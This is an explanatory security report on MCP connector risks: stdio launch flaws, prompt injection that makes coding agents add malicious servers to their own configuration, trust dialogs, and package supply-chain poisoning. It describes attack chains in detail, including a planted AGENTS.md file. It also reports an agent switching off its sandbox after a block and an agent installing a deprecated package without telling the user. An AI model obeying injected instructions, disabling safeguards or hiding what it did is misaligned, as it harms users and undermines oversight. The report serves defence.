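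Later research found a route that an attacker can use without an account. Flowise users share workflows as files, and a file can contain the settings of a stdio connector. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Flowise Flaw Gives Attackers Full Server Control* reports Obsidian Security's finding that importing such a file is enough to run the command it contains. As the workflow loads, the editor queries the connector for its tools, which starts the process before the user has saved or approved anything. Self-hosted installations are vulnerable by default, but Flowise's own cloud service is not.

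When a logged-in user imports a file containing the launch command, the command's source in the trace is the file's author. The user only carries it across the trust boundary, much as a colleague might by opening an infected attachment. Access controls on the import function would treat the import as an ordinary action by a legitimate user.

The filter was hard to repair. Vulners' *CVE-2026-40933 Flowise* describes a flaw in versions before 3.1.0 that let a logged-in attacker run arbitrary stdio commands. A later record, Vulners' *CVE-2026-56274 Flowise*, covers versions before 3.1.2 and attributes the flaw to incomplete checks of command options and a pattern for blocking local files that attackers could evade. An attacker could use an account with any role. Obsidian said that attackers could also bypass the official fix for the first flaw, and argued that Flowise should leave stdio off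 unless an operator needs it.

### Catalogue, allowlist and filter

An operator can refuse stdio, accept only identifiers from a catalogue, check the full argument list, filter special characters, or require login. These measures have very different effects on the three cases.

| Remedy | Letta | Langflow | Flowise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse stdio on the server | Stops the launch | Stops the launch, but visitors keep their superuser session | Stops the launch |
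| Catalogue of approved identifiers | Stops the attacker's command | Stops it only if a visitor's session cannot edit the catalogue | Stops it if imported files can hold only identifiers |
| Check the full argument list | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules | Attackers got around successive versions |
| Filter special characters | No real obstacle | No real obstacle | OX got past it |
| Require login | The attacker had an account | Stops anonymous visitors | The victim was logged in |

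Refusing stdio is the simplest choice for a service whose customers only need remote connectors. The server code that handles requests has to refuse it, and the service has to check again before the launch, in case an older record or an import still contains a command. However, customers lose every connector that exists only as a local program.

Requiring a login reduces the number of possible attackers and gives the operator an account to investigate, but it keeps out very few attackers if anyone can register. Attackers had to log in to reach the stdio flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to many different models, so the value of that login requirement depended on who could get an account.

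A catalogue of preset commands, which Cantina also recommends, keeps local connectors available. The difference from a filter shows when the company's service receives a request for the database connector. With an allowlist of program names and a character filter, the exchange might go like this:

```
request:  command = npx
          args    = -y, @example/customer-db-connector
check:    npx permitted?  yes      special characters?  none
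result:   start what the request describes
```

Now an attacker replaces the package name with that of a package they have published. The program is still `npx`, the new name contains no forbidden character, and the answers to both checks stay the same. The server downloads the attacker's package and runs it. With a catalogue, the request has no place for a package name:

```
request:  server = customer-db
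          schema = sales
check:    identifier in catalogue?  yes      schema is sales or support?  yes
result:   start the command stored for customer-db
```

With a catalogue, an attacker can request only a connector that the company has already approved or one that does not exist. The service ignores any `command` field they add or rejects the request. The developers of a catalogue only have to know its entries, whereas the developers of a filter would have to know every dangerous option of every permitted program, including options that future versions may add.

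Langflow's July bulletin describes the same weakness with Docker. Docker runs software in containers, which normally have little access to the host machine, but its arguments can attach the host's folders and devices to a container. IBM reports that Langflow did not fully filter these arguments, so a logged-in attacker could read or change sensitive host files (CVE-2026-17626). The bulletin lists a separate flaw, CVE-2026-17630, under the category "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs".

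Checking all the arguments can be strong protection if the check accepts only exact, complete lists. But those lists amount to a catalogue of allowed commands, so it would be simpler to let users send an entry's identifier. A check that lets the sender choose any package name, path or option leaves part of the command under the sender's control.

The catalogue principle also applies to workflows outside MCP. The March flaw in Langflow, CVE-2026-33017, let anonymous callers who asked to run a public workflow supply their own definition, including code. Aviral Srivastava, who found the flaw, told The Hacker News that requiring login would break the public feature. He proposed that the server stop accepting definitions from callers and run only the one it had stored.

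Catalogues also have weak points. The schema name in the example needs a fixed set of values, or it becomes an unrestricted argument again. Anyone who can write to the catalogue can choose commands, so the inputs that reach the catalogue need tracing too. An entry that names a package without a version may run different code later. Some products are sold on the ability to add any connector. Their operators cannot rely on a catalogue and have to assume that each customer will run hostile code, so isolating the process is their main defence.

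### Servers open to the internet

The cases so far concern applications that launch servers. Padilla's assessment instead covers MCP servers that anyone on the internet can contact. It excludes stdio, so it gives no estimate of how many hosted services have a flaw like Letta's. It does show that a stranger's input can also become a command through the arguments of a tool call.

Padilla ran four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026. He gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories, public certificate logs and search engines for internet-connected machines. The largest scan had 4,110 candidates. His software sent each address an MCP handshake, and 640 different servers responded correctly across the four scans.

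He then tested 414 of them with 34 modules. Thirteen modules examined a server's description of itself, and 21 were written to interact with the server, for example by sending test input to its tools or comparing two copies of its tool list. He did not run denial-of-service tests. He checked by hand the findings that the software rated as high confidence.

Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to maintainers, 19 of which were public when he wrote. His automated tests also flagged 38 servers for command injection, where text in a tool's arguments might reach a shell or a database query as code. They flagged 29 for server-side request forgery, where a caller makes the server contact addresses that the caller cannot reach directly. These counts are less certain than the 68 because Padilla has not measured how often the tests are wrong.

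In one case study, he asked a server to fetch a cloud provider's metadata address, from which machines can obtain credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, against a baseline of 0.3 seconds, and he infers that the credentials were accessible. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but metadata services normally answer almost at once, so a timeout would explain the delay at least as well as successful access would.

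In the headline figure, 380 of the 414 servers, or 91.8 percent, lacked OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access through a login service. Padilla calls these servers unauthenticated in his discussion, although in his results he mentions servers that used API keys or fixed tokens instead. In a separate count from the third scan, 106 of 464 servers, about 23 percent, let callers use tools without any credential, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

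The selection also pushes both figures upward. Padilla writes that he tested only servers reachable without authentication, and servers that answered the handshake with an authentication error were excluded. Well-protected servers were therefore likely to be left out, so the percentages cannot be applied to all MCP servers on the internet.

Padilla also counted 687 tools for running shell commands without authentication, though one server can have many such tools. He identified them from their names, descriptions and parameters, and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands. He describes the servers rated critical as those with unauthenticated shell execution, and found at most 41 in one scan, under a tenth of the servers in that scan. A caller who finds one doesn't need a launch configuration to run commands on it.

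Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 did not answer three days later, but only 9 of the 41 critical ones had gone. Padilla suggests that the dangerous servers last longer because production work depends on them. One three-day interval is weak evidence for this, but an operator should not count on an exposed server disappearing by itself.

When a company hosts both the agent and its connectors, the auditor has to keep tracing inputs past the launch. Even if the database connector starts from a fixed catalogue entry, it may pass a tool argument to a shell. The auditor can search the connector's code for calls that start processes or build queries, then trace each value they use back to the `tools/call` request and to whoever can send one.

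## Deciding who may change the configuration on a developer's machine

The launch configuration on a developer's laptop is usually a text file, and anyone who can write to it can choose a program for the client to start. A threat model therefore has to record who can write to the file and whether the developer sees a new entry before the client runs it.

### Five authors of a launch configuration

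The entry for the customer database could have come from any of these authors:

| Author | How the entry arrives | Who else may be behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | By hand, or through the client's command line | Whoever wrote the setup guide the user copied |
| An administrator | A managed file or a central console | Anyone who takes over the administrator's account |
| A cloned project | A file in the repository, such as `.mcp.json` | Anyone who can get a change into the repository |
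| An install link | A web link that opens the client with the entry filled in | The author of the web page |
| The agent | A file edit or shell command that the model requests | Anyone whose text the model reads |

Clients often combine several files, which makes it harder to tell who wrote an entry. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks an organization's managed settings highest in Claude Code, followed by command-line options and then `.claude/settings.local.json`. The page assigns this last file to the user, but it sits inside the project, and a repository can contain a file with that name too. Utevsky's *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report from the security company Adversa AI, warns that such a file would outrank the project's shared settings. A reviewer who checks only the shared file would miss it.

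### How text becomes a running program

An agent that can write to its own configuration gives outsiders a path from text to code:

1. The agent reads a web page, bug report or instruction file that contains an order to add a connector.
2. The model takes the order for part of its task and requests an edit to the configuration file.
3. The host application writes the edit to disk.
4. The client finds the new entry, immediately or at its next start, and launches the command.

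The attacker has to fool the model only once, in the second step. After that, the host and client act as they would for any connector.

Many coding agents can already run shell commands, but an attacker may gain more by getting the agent to edit the configuration file. A host may ask for approval before a shell command but not before a file edit. It may also confine the agent's shell commands to a sandbox, whereas Utevsky found that Claude Code starts MCP servers outside any sandbox, with the user's full privileges. The new entry also persists, so the client starts the program again in later sessions even if the model never sees the attacker's text again.

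### Windsurf and Cursor

In OX Security's attack on the code editor Windsurf, the victim visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. When Windsurf then requests content from the site, the site returns a different version that contains a malicious instruction. According to OX Security, Windsurf proposes an edit to its `mcp.json` file without showing what will change, makes the edit and immediately starts the new server. OX published a video of the attack working but did not report how often the model followed the malicious instruction.

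PolicyLayer's *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE (CVE-2026-30615)* says the attack needed "zero user interaction". That overstates OX's finding, since the victim had to copy a prompt first. The official CVE description says only that no *further* interaction is necessary once Windsurf processes the attacker's page.

Sources also give different impressions of whether Windsurf has fixed the flaw. *CVE-2026-30615*, an entry on the tracking site CVEFeed, recommends installing the latest version, which suggests that a fix exists. But this advice looks generic, because the entry names no fixed version and also recommends sanitizing all HTML content, which an ordinary Windsurf user cannot do. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) reproduces the official record, which lists version 1.9544.26 as vulnerable and has not changed since its publication on 15 April. OX's announcement listed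 the flaw as reported, not patched.

None of this shows that the flaw has been fixed, so a threat model should treat Windsurf as vulnerable until its maker names a corrected version. A team can test its own copy by asking the agent to add a harmless configuration entry and checking whether the editor shows the full change and waits for approval.

Cursor had a similar flaw a year earlier. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, links Cursor's advisory GHSA-4cxx-hrm3-49rm to CVE-2025-54135. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail*, versions below 1.3.9 let the agent write files in the open project without approval. The agent needed approval to edit existing dotfiles, whose names begin with a dot and which often hold settings, but not to create new ones. Developers were therefore easier to attack if their project did not already have a `.cursor/mcp.json`, the file that configures connectors.

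Aim Labs, which found the flaw, also found that suggested edits to `mcp.json` were written to disk and took effect before the user accepted them, SecurityWeek reports, so rejecting an edit would have been too late. Cursor responded by requiring approval before the agent writes to such files, according to Cantina. SC Media says the fix came in version 1.3, but the official record lists all versions below 1.3.9 as affected, so 1.3.9 is the safer minimum for administrators to require.

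The new rule also had a gap. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) explains that Cursor's check for protected file names was case-sensitive up to version 1.6.23. Many laptops use case-insensitive file systems, so an injected instruction could reach a protected file by changing the capitalization of its name. Version 1.7 fixed this.

### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

Software from Forever Security, a company that monitors coding agents, stopped a customer's agent from installing `function-color`, a malicious package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The instruction to install it came from a file named `AGENTS.md` in the customer's Downloads folder. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents project instructions, and the attacker had aimed this one at Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

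A website can save a file to Downloads without the user clicking anything. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) notes that operating systems prompt the user before running a downloaded program but do not apply this protection to plain text. Codex ignores an `AGENTS.md` in an untrusted folder, but earlier work in Downloads can make that folder trusted.

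Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) dates Forever's report to 22 October and describes the test. In an isolated virtual machine, the researchers visited a test page, which saved the file when they left. They then started Codex in Downloads and gave it a task. In more than 90 percent of attempts, Codex added a server called "project tools" to its own configuration and installed the package before starting the task. Most runs used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once.

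The planted file was 13 kilobytes long and read like ordinary engineering guidelines. This helped the attack, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package. Codex wrote the entry to `~/.codex/config.toml`, which applies to all of the user's projects, so every later session also started the attacker's program.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own instruction file, which asked the agent to send its model requests through a supposed company gateway that the researchers controlled. Claude Code did so about half the time. Each request carried the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they also ran code within the same session.

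Claude Code's rate was about half of Codex's, but the two tests used different files and counted different outcomes, so the rates do not show how the tools compare in ease of attack. The published accounts also give percentages without the number of runs. It is unclear how the Claude Code attack relates to a January 2026 patch, listed by Utevsky, that stopped project files from redirecting Claude Code's requests. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that Forever's attack placed the same setting in "a settings file", without specifying which one.

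About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Clubic reports that Claude Code was started there more than 1,300 times. Forever sells agent monitoring, so other developers may behave differently from its customers.

Forever's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. This reasonably describes reading the file but does not settle whether the host should let the agent register a server without asking. In 2025, Cursor began requiring its agent to ask before registering a server, and the agent could still follow project instructions.

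The researchers advise users to read any unfamiliar instruction file before an agent does, but there is some evidence that this is hard. In a study described in Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026), 15 people each reviewed three project guides and flagged anything unusual. None of them identified the malicious instructions, although agents followed such instructions in up to 85 percent of tests. Those instructions caused data leaks rather than configuration changes, but a reviewer would face much the same problem with Forever's 13-kilobyte file.

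### What SEP-1024 requires of an install link

The install link is the only one of the five routes for which MCP has a detailed consent rule. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), proposed in July 2025, became SEP-1024 and is now a final part of the standard. It requires a client with one-click setup to warn the user and get explicit approval before executing any command to install or configure a local server. The full text also requires the client to show the whole command, including every argument and parameter, and to let the user cancel.

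The proposal states that users might approve a malicious command despite the warning, that an attacker might make a command look legitimate, and that a client might implement the dialog badly. It recommends sandboxing and signatures for these remaining risks but does not require them.

Utevsky gives the example of an attack called DeepJack, in which a link opens Cursor's installation dialog with a command so long that part of it scrolls out of view. The dialog contains the whole command, but the user sees only part of it before approving. Environment variables such as `PATH` may be another gap, since they can change what runs but the rule does not name them. A careful client would show them as well.

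SEP-1024 covers new one-click installations but not existing servers. It does not mention configuration entries that an agent writes, that come with a cloned project, or that somebody edits after approval.

### An approval that belonged to a name

Cursor used to ask for approval when it first found a server in a project's configuration, then tied that approval to the server's name. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed that an attacker with write access to a shared repository could commit an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then change the command but keep the name. After the colleague's next update from the repository, Cursor would run the new command without asking, and would run it again each time the project opened.

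With the developer's database connector, the two ways of remembering an approval would work like this:

```
approved in March:  customer-db   starts the company's connector
file in July:       customer-db   starts a different program

approval by name:      customer-db = customer-db     start
approval by content:   July entry ≠ March entry      ask again
```

The colleague in this example did nothing careless. The March entry was harmless, and reading it more closely would not have revealed the July one.

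The researchers, from the security company Check Point, told Cursor about the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. When they tested that version, any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered a new prompt.

### Projects that bring their own servers

Teams put server entries in repositories so that a new colleague gets the same connectors without any setup. Coding agents that read these entries usually show a single prompt first, asking whether the user trusts the folder.

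ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports Check Point's finding that a project's `.mcp.json` could start a malicious server in Claude Code without any warning. According to Utevsky, Anthropic fixed this in October 2025 by delaying the launch until after the trust dialog. Utevsky then examined what happens once the user accepts.

In tests of Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI, all four could start servers from a project as soon as the user trusted the folder, and "yes" was the preselected answer.

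| Agent | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

In Claude Code, the repository needs one file that defines the server and another that approves it on the user's behalf. Utevsky, who tested version 2.1.129, reports that dialogs before version 2.1 warned that `.mcp.json` could run code and let users trust the folder with its servers disabled.

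Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes a similar path in Codex. Codex lets a project define hooks, which are commands that run at fixed moments such as the start of a session. It stores a hash of each hook's definition, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the definition does, and skips the hook until the user has reviewed it. Codex did not apply this check to server entries, which also launch commands at startup. A server entry in the same project ran once the user trusted the folder.

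Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* examined configuration changes made after a user has trusted a project folder. In Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, an attacker could then alter the project's server entry, and the agent would run the new command at its next start. Cursor had fixed much the same problem in its editor the year before. According to Microsoft's documentation, which Mindgard also cites, VS Code requires the user to confirm trust again when a server's configuration changes.

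Cursor's editor and command-line agent are separate products with different dialogs. So are VS Code, made by Microsoft, and Copilot CLI, made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. A threat model should therefore record behavior by product and version rather than by vendor.

Claude Code cannot show a trust dialog when it runs in an automated build, and Anthropic's official GitHub action enables project servers automatically. Utevsky showed that a pull request containing a malicious `.mcp.json` could start a program on the build machine and send out the machine's environment variables, which often include deployment keys. He advises against running Claude Code this way on pull requests from people the team does not trust.

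### Does trusting a folder amount to consent?

Mindgard reported its findings in February 2026. Anthropic closed the report as informative, OpenAI gave it the lowest priority, and Google called the behaviour intended. None of the vendors disputed the behaviour Mindgard described. Anthropic holds that a user who trusts a workspace also trusts its future contents and should rely on code review to catch bad changes. It similarly told Utevsky that a user who accepts the dialog consents to the project's full configuration, including its servers.

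The vendors have a good argument for a broad trust decision. A coding agent is supposed to build and test the project, and both run code from the repository. Datadog Security Labs lists many other ways a repository can run code at startup and demonstrated one in Claude Code, where a project setting changed `PATH` so that the agent ran the repository's version of `git`. Someone who opens a hostile repository is therefore in danger even if every server entry needs separate approval. Datadog advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects on a disposable machine without credentials.

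That argument works better for a stranger's repository than for one the developer has used for months. The developer made a sensible decision about the familiar repository's contents at the time, but the agent also applies that decision to later changes by people who may have joined the project since. Mindgard notes that the dialog does not mention that the decision covers later changes. Mindgard also doubts that a reviewer would notice one altered word in a configuration file among forty changed files, especially a reviewer who doesn't know that the word starts a program.

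Utevsky accepts Anthropic's right to place the boundary at the trust dialog but objects that users do not know what they are agreeing to. He compares the server settings with `bypassPermissions`, which lets the model use Claude Code's built-in tools without asking. If a project requests that mode, a red warning appears with "No, exit" preselected. A project's servers get no second warning, although they start without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different surfaces and that an extra warning on one does not mean the other lacks a boundary. This explains the difference in design, but users still cannot tell from the current dialog that a program is about to start.

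Gal Weizman of Forever Security goes further and says the prompt "provides zero protection". Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* quotes him after Anthropic and Microsoft declined his reports on another flaw, citing folder trust. He argues that an agent is unusable in an untrusted folder, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'", but he gives no figures for this.

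### How often people approve

Anthropic has measured how often users approve a different prompt, the one that appears before a single action such as running a command. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a rate of 97 percent, and Resilient Cyber cites an earlier figure of 93 percent. Users could approve this often even if they read every prompt, because most requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges.

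Anthropic also tested people on commands known to be dangerous, which is better evidence. Hyrax, a software vendor that summarized the study, reports that participants caught 143 of 1,053 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

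Anthropic published the comparison in support of auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, judges the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, about 89 percent. That result may not carry over to project servers, because the client starts them without the model taking any action that a classifier could judge.

OpenAI objected to Mindgard's proposal, saying that a prompt after every configuration change would add to approval fatigue, particularly if several developer tools did the same. Mindgard answered that server entries often stay unchanged for months, so most users would see no prompt in an ordinary week.

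Mindgard is probably right about the number of prompts, and the decline over a session suggests that rare prompts get more attention than frequent ones. But even early in a session, the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. A prompt about a changed server would have to work better than that to be much of a defence, and it might if it showed the old command beside the new one. Hyrax reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do read some requests. But rejecting an unsuitable plan is easier than recognizing an attack, and nobody in this dispute has published an acceptance rate for folder-trust prompts.

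### Four ways to control changes

The main options differ in which authors they restrain.

| Control | Agent adds an entry | New project brings an entry | Approved entry changes in the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected files | Stops it or asks, if the check covers every way of writing | No effect | No effect |
| Administrator-only list | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Approval bound to a hash of the full entry | Asks, if the agent cannot write approvals | Asks | Asks |
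| Prompt for every change | Asks, if the client notices the change | Asks, if new entries count as changes | Asks, if the client notices the change |

**Protected files** guard against configuration changes made by the agent. Cursor's history shows that a check must cover many routes, from creating a file to writing its name in different capitals. Utevsky mentions another, an attack called SymJack, in which a disguised copy operation reaches the settings through a symbolic link (a file that points to another file). The check should therefore apply to the file that will actually change, and it has to cover shell commands as well as the editor's own writing tool.

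Whatever restricts changes to the configuration has to be outside the agent's control. In Forever's test of Cursor's built-in browser, the sandbox blocked a command, and the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the attacker's page told it to. File permissions enforced by the operating system are harder to get around, provided the agent doesn't run under an account that can change them.

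With **administrator-only lists**, developers don't have to make a judgement when a server launches. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes three forms: a fixed set of servers, servers supplied alongside those that users add, and lists that filter what users configure. Only the fixed set leaves the choice entirely to administrators. Developers who want a new connector then have to wait for an administrator, and some will probably look for a way around the list.

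Utevsky recommends managed settings for individual developers too, because a cloned project cannot override them. He suggests approving project servers from a list of trusted names. If the client compares only names, this repeats the flaw in CVE-2025-54136, because a hostile project can give its own server a trusted name such as `customer-db`. His alternative, an empty list, avoids the problem by disabling all project servers.

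**Approval bound to a hash** lets the developer decide but limits each approval to the version the developer saw. In Mindgard's version, the client hashes the configuration files and every file they refer to, stores the hash with the approval, and recalculates it at the start of each session. If the hashes differ, the client shows what changed and who committed it, then waits for a decision. If the developer refuses, the client does not start the server.

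The stored hashes need the same protection as the configuration, because an agent that can write to both files can add an entry and approve it. Hashes also only detect changes made after approval, so they don't help if someone approves an entry that was malicious from the start.

Prompting for every change can be equivalent to a hash check, and Cursor's version 1.3 behaves almost like one. The two can differ in when the client checks for changes. A client that prompts only when someone edits the file in its own window will miss a change that arrives from the repository while the client is closed. Comparing the entry with the approved version just before launch catches both kinds of change. Prompting for every added space also interrupts the user, which a client could avoid by comparing the parsed fields instead of the raw text.

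Any comparison the client makes has to include the working directory and environment variables as well as the command and arguments. Replacing an API key in the `env` block would then cause a prompt, which is a reason to keep the key elsewhere. The comparison should also cover scripts in the repository. Datadog Security Labs points out that Codex's hash for a hook covers its definition but not the script it runs, so an attacker can change the script without changing the definition. Mindgard's proposal includes such local files, but when an entry has `npx` download a package, the package's code can change while the entry and its hash stay the same.

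## Establishing what code the launch command will run

Even if the client compares the database connector's entry with the approved one before every launch, `npx -y @example/customer-db-connector` can run different code tomorrow, because the entry contains only the package's name.

### How a package runner turns a name into a program

A package runner gets its code from a public registry, which is npm for `npx` and the Python Package Index (PyPI) for `uvx`. It works roughly like this:

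1. It looks up the name in the registry. The prefix `@example` belongs to whoever registered it, who need not have any connection to the database's maker.
2. It picks a version. If the entry doesn't give one, this is normally the newest release.
3. It reads the package's list of dependencies, which are other packages that the code needs. These lists often give a range, such as "1.0 or later", so the runner picks a version within each range. It then does the same for the dependencies of those packages.
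4. It downloads the whole set, keeps a copy in a cache and starts the program.

Later launches may reuse the cached copy. When the runner next builds the set of packages from scratch, a new release of any of them can change what runs on the laptop.

A developer can add a version number to the entry. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* gives the form `some-mcp-server@1.2.3` for `npx` and `some-mcp-server==1.2.3` for `uvx`. This pins the server's release, but the runner can still install different versions of the server's dependencies.

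Such changes have broken servers by accident. In a discussion among users of the Lean proof assistant, Nawrocki and Dressler (2025) trace one MCP server's failure to an automatic update of its dependencies by `uvx`. Dressler fixed it by requiring exactly version 1.12.3 of the MCP kit instead of 1.12.3 or later. As a stopgap, another user set `UV_CONSTRAINT`, an environment variable that limits which versions `uvx` may choose. Like other variables in the `env` block, it can change what code runs.

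The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2026, when version 2.0.0 of the official Python kit removed a module that many servers used. Zuplo's *ModuleNotFoundError* explains that a server crashed at startup if its requirements allowed any later version, and that the loose requirement often belonged to a dependency of a dependency. Developers noticed these changes because the server stopped working, whereas a hostile release would usually be written to keep it working.

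### Fifteen sets of dependencies behind one pinned version

Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes how Corelight, a network-security company, measured this drift on an administrator's workstation in its lab. The workstation's coding assistants started their servers through `uvx`, and each configuration entry named an exact release or Git commit. Over five weeks, one server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies although nobody had changed its entry. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP kit.

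One community server's project had a lock file, which pins the exact version of every dependency and records a hash of its contents. But `uvx` ignored the lock file and used the package's declared version ranges, so it chose versions of about 60 packages again whenever it rebuilt the environment. It didn't rebuild at every launch, because it could usually start the server from its cache. Even so, Corelight found 19 different builds there, all made from one release and commit, which works out at a new build roughly every second day.

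Corelight then froze the code of five servers. It installed each one once from a hash-pinned lock file, switched off update checks and had the assistant launch the installed program directly.

| | Pinned release, started by `uvx` | Frozen server |
|---|---|---|
| Server's own code | Fixed | Fixed to a commit |
| Dependencies | Chosen again at each rebuild | Installed once, with hashes checked |
| Can a launch download code? | Yes | No |
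| Result | 15 sets in five weeks | Same package list at all 457 starts in two weeks |

The frozen servers' result was largely expected, because starting them no longer involved a package runner. The 457 starts mainly show that nothing else on the machine, such as a built-in updater, changed the package list. Two weeks was long enough for a fair test, because at the earlier rate `uvx` would have rebuilt an environment about seven times. However, Corelight compared package lists, which would not reveal a file altered after installation.

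For the company's database connector, a frozen entry might look like this, with an invented path and the `env` block left out:

```json
"customer-db": {
  "command": "/opt/connectors/customer-db/bin/customer-db-connector",
  "args": ["--schema", "sales"]
}
```

The entry now points to files that an administrator has installed. The files should belong to an account that the agent can't use, or the agent could replace the program without changing the configuration.

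Frozen code also misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions `uvx` would have installed that day, evidently because the lock file was already out of date. Some of those packages were security-sensitive. James Lagermann, who ran the measurement, checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. A team that freezes its connectors without doing similar work lowers its risk from bad updates but raises its risk from unpatched flaws.

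The prevalence of the problem is less clear. Corelight reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab, and found that the recommended installation of 23 would fetch dependencies from a public registry. Some of the 23 fetch them at every launch, and others only when someone installs the server or builds its container image. Servers that fetch dependencies only at installation can't drift between launches. Lagermann also says that every administrator he has spoken to had at least one affected server, but he doesn't say how many he asked.

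### A malicious release that was minutes old

Drift led to a compromise at the research company FutureSearch on 24 March 2026, when an engineer opened Cursor. The company's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains that the editor automatically loaded an old, mostly deprecated MCP server. That server required `litellm`, the Python package of the LiteLLM gateway, without specifying a version, so `uvx` downloaded the newest release, which attackers had uploaded minutes earlier.

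The release contained a file that Python runs whenever it starts. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says the malicious code appeared to collect environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords. The code needed no prompt injection or tool call to run. An approval check on the configuration would not have stopped it because the entry was unchanged.

The engineer noticed the attack only because the attackers had made a mistake. The malicious file started another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and so on until about 11,000 processes froze the machine. FutureSearch later counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. LiteLLM's notice gives a longer danger period, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, which is safer to use when deciding which machines to examine.

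Pinning the old server's version would not have prevented this, because the open requirement was part of the server. A narrower version range might not have helped either. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* notes that the attackers in a series of npm compromises used patch releases, the smallest kind of update, which even a narrow range accepts. Only a lock file that specified an exact version of `litellm`, and that the installer used, would have kept the new release out.

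FutureSearch has since moved its server to its own machines, so a poisoned dependency can no longer run on a user's laptop. It could still run on FutureSearch's server and reach any secrets there, but the company now has one installation to check. Users can also reduce their exposure by deleting the entries for servers they no longer use, because a client may still start those servers.

### Abandoned servers chosen by agents

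Often the developer makes a request such as "set up a GitHub MCP" and leaves a coding agent to choose the package. Glow Labs, the research group of a security company, examined transcripts of real coding sessions in which the agent chose a server that its maintainers had abandoned. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, Help Net Security's article on the study, describes an agent that chose an old reference server from Anthropic over GitHub's own server.

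In 98 percent of the sessions, the agent appears to have taken the name from the model's training data. In the other 2 percent, the user had asked for the old package by name. Glow Labs found the pattern in several coding tools and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, so the study can't measure how often agents make this mistake. The 98 percent figure describes where the names of those deprecated servers came from.

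The abandoned packages are still widely used, with more than 17.3 million downloads from npm since July 2025. That total includes repeated downloads by the same machines and downloads triggered by configurations that people wrote before the servers were abandoned, so it doesn't measure how many people use the packages or how often agents choose them.

Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the old reference servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. Injected text can lead the agent to make the server start any program instead of the browser, so a developer who has approved web browsing has in effect approved running commands. The failed boundary is inside the server, between the arguments of a tool call and the process the server starts.

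The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025 and no longer fix it. Glow Labs had seen no attacks that used the flaw. Pinning doesn't help, since every copy of the last release has the flaw, and waiting for an update doesn't help either.

Removing the package from npm is also difficult. npm allows it only if the package has one owner, had under 300 downloads in the preceding week and has no other public package depending on it. The old GitHub server has six owners and had 185,239 downloads in one week. The maintainers said they would consider deprecating the package. Deprecation produces a warning, but `npx` still installs deprecated packages. In one session the agent received such a warning, installed the package anyway and didn't tell the user.

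Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, proposes that the makers of coding agents block deprecated servers or warn about them, but notes that every maker would have to do so. A company can act sooner by searching its configurations for deprecated packages under the name `@modelcontextprotocol` and approving one current server for each service. It should then have the agent choose from the approved servers, because the agent's own lookup has proved unreliable.

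### Packages that somebody made to do harm

An MCP directory lists servers and often links to packages stored elsewhere. OX Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 directories, and nine accepted it "with no review", according to the company's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*. The test shows that a listing is no evidence of safety, but not how many people would have installed the server. OX Security advises users to install only from verified sources, such as GitHub's MCP registry.

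Even a careful review at the time of listing would have approved `postmark-mcp`, an npm package for sending email through the Postmark service. Security company Koi, which discovered the attack in 2025, reports that the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled. The model could not detect this because the tool's output still showed that the email had been sent.

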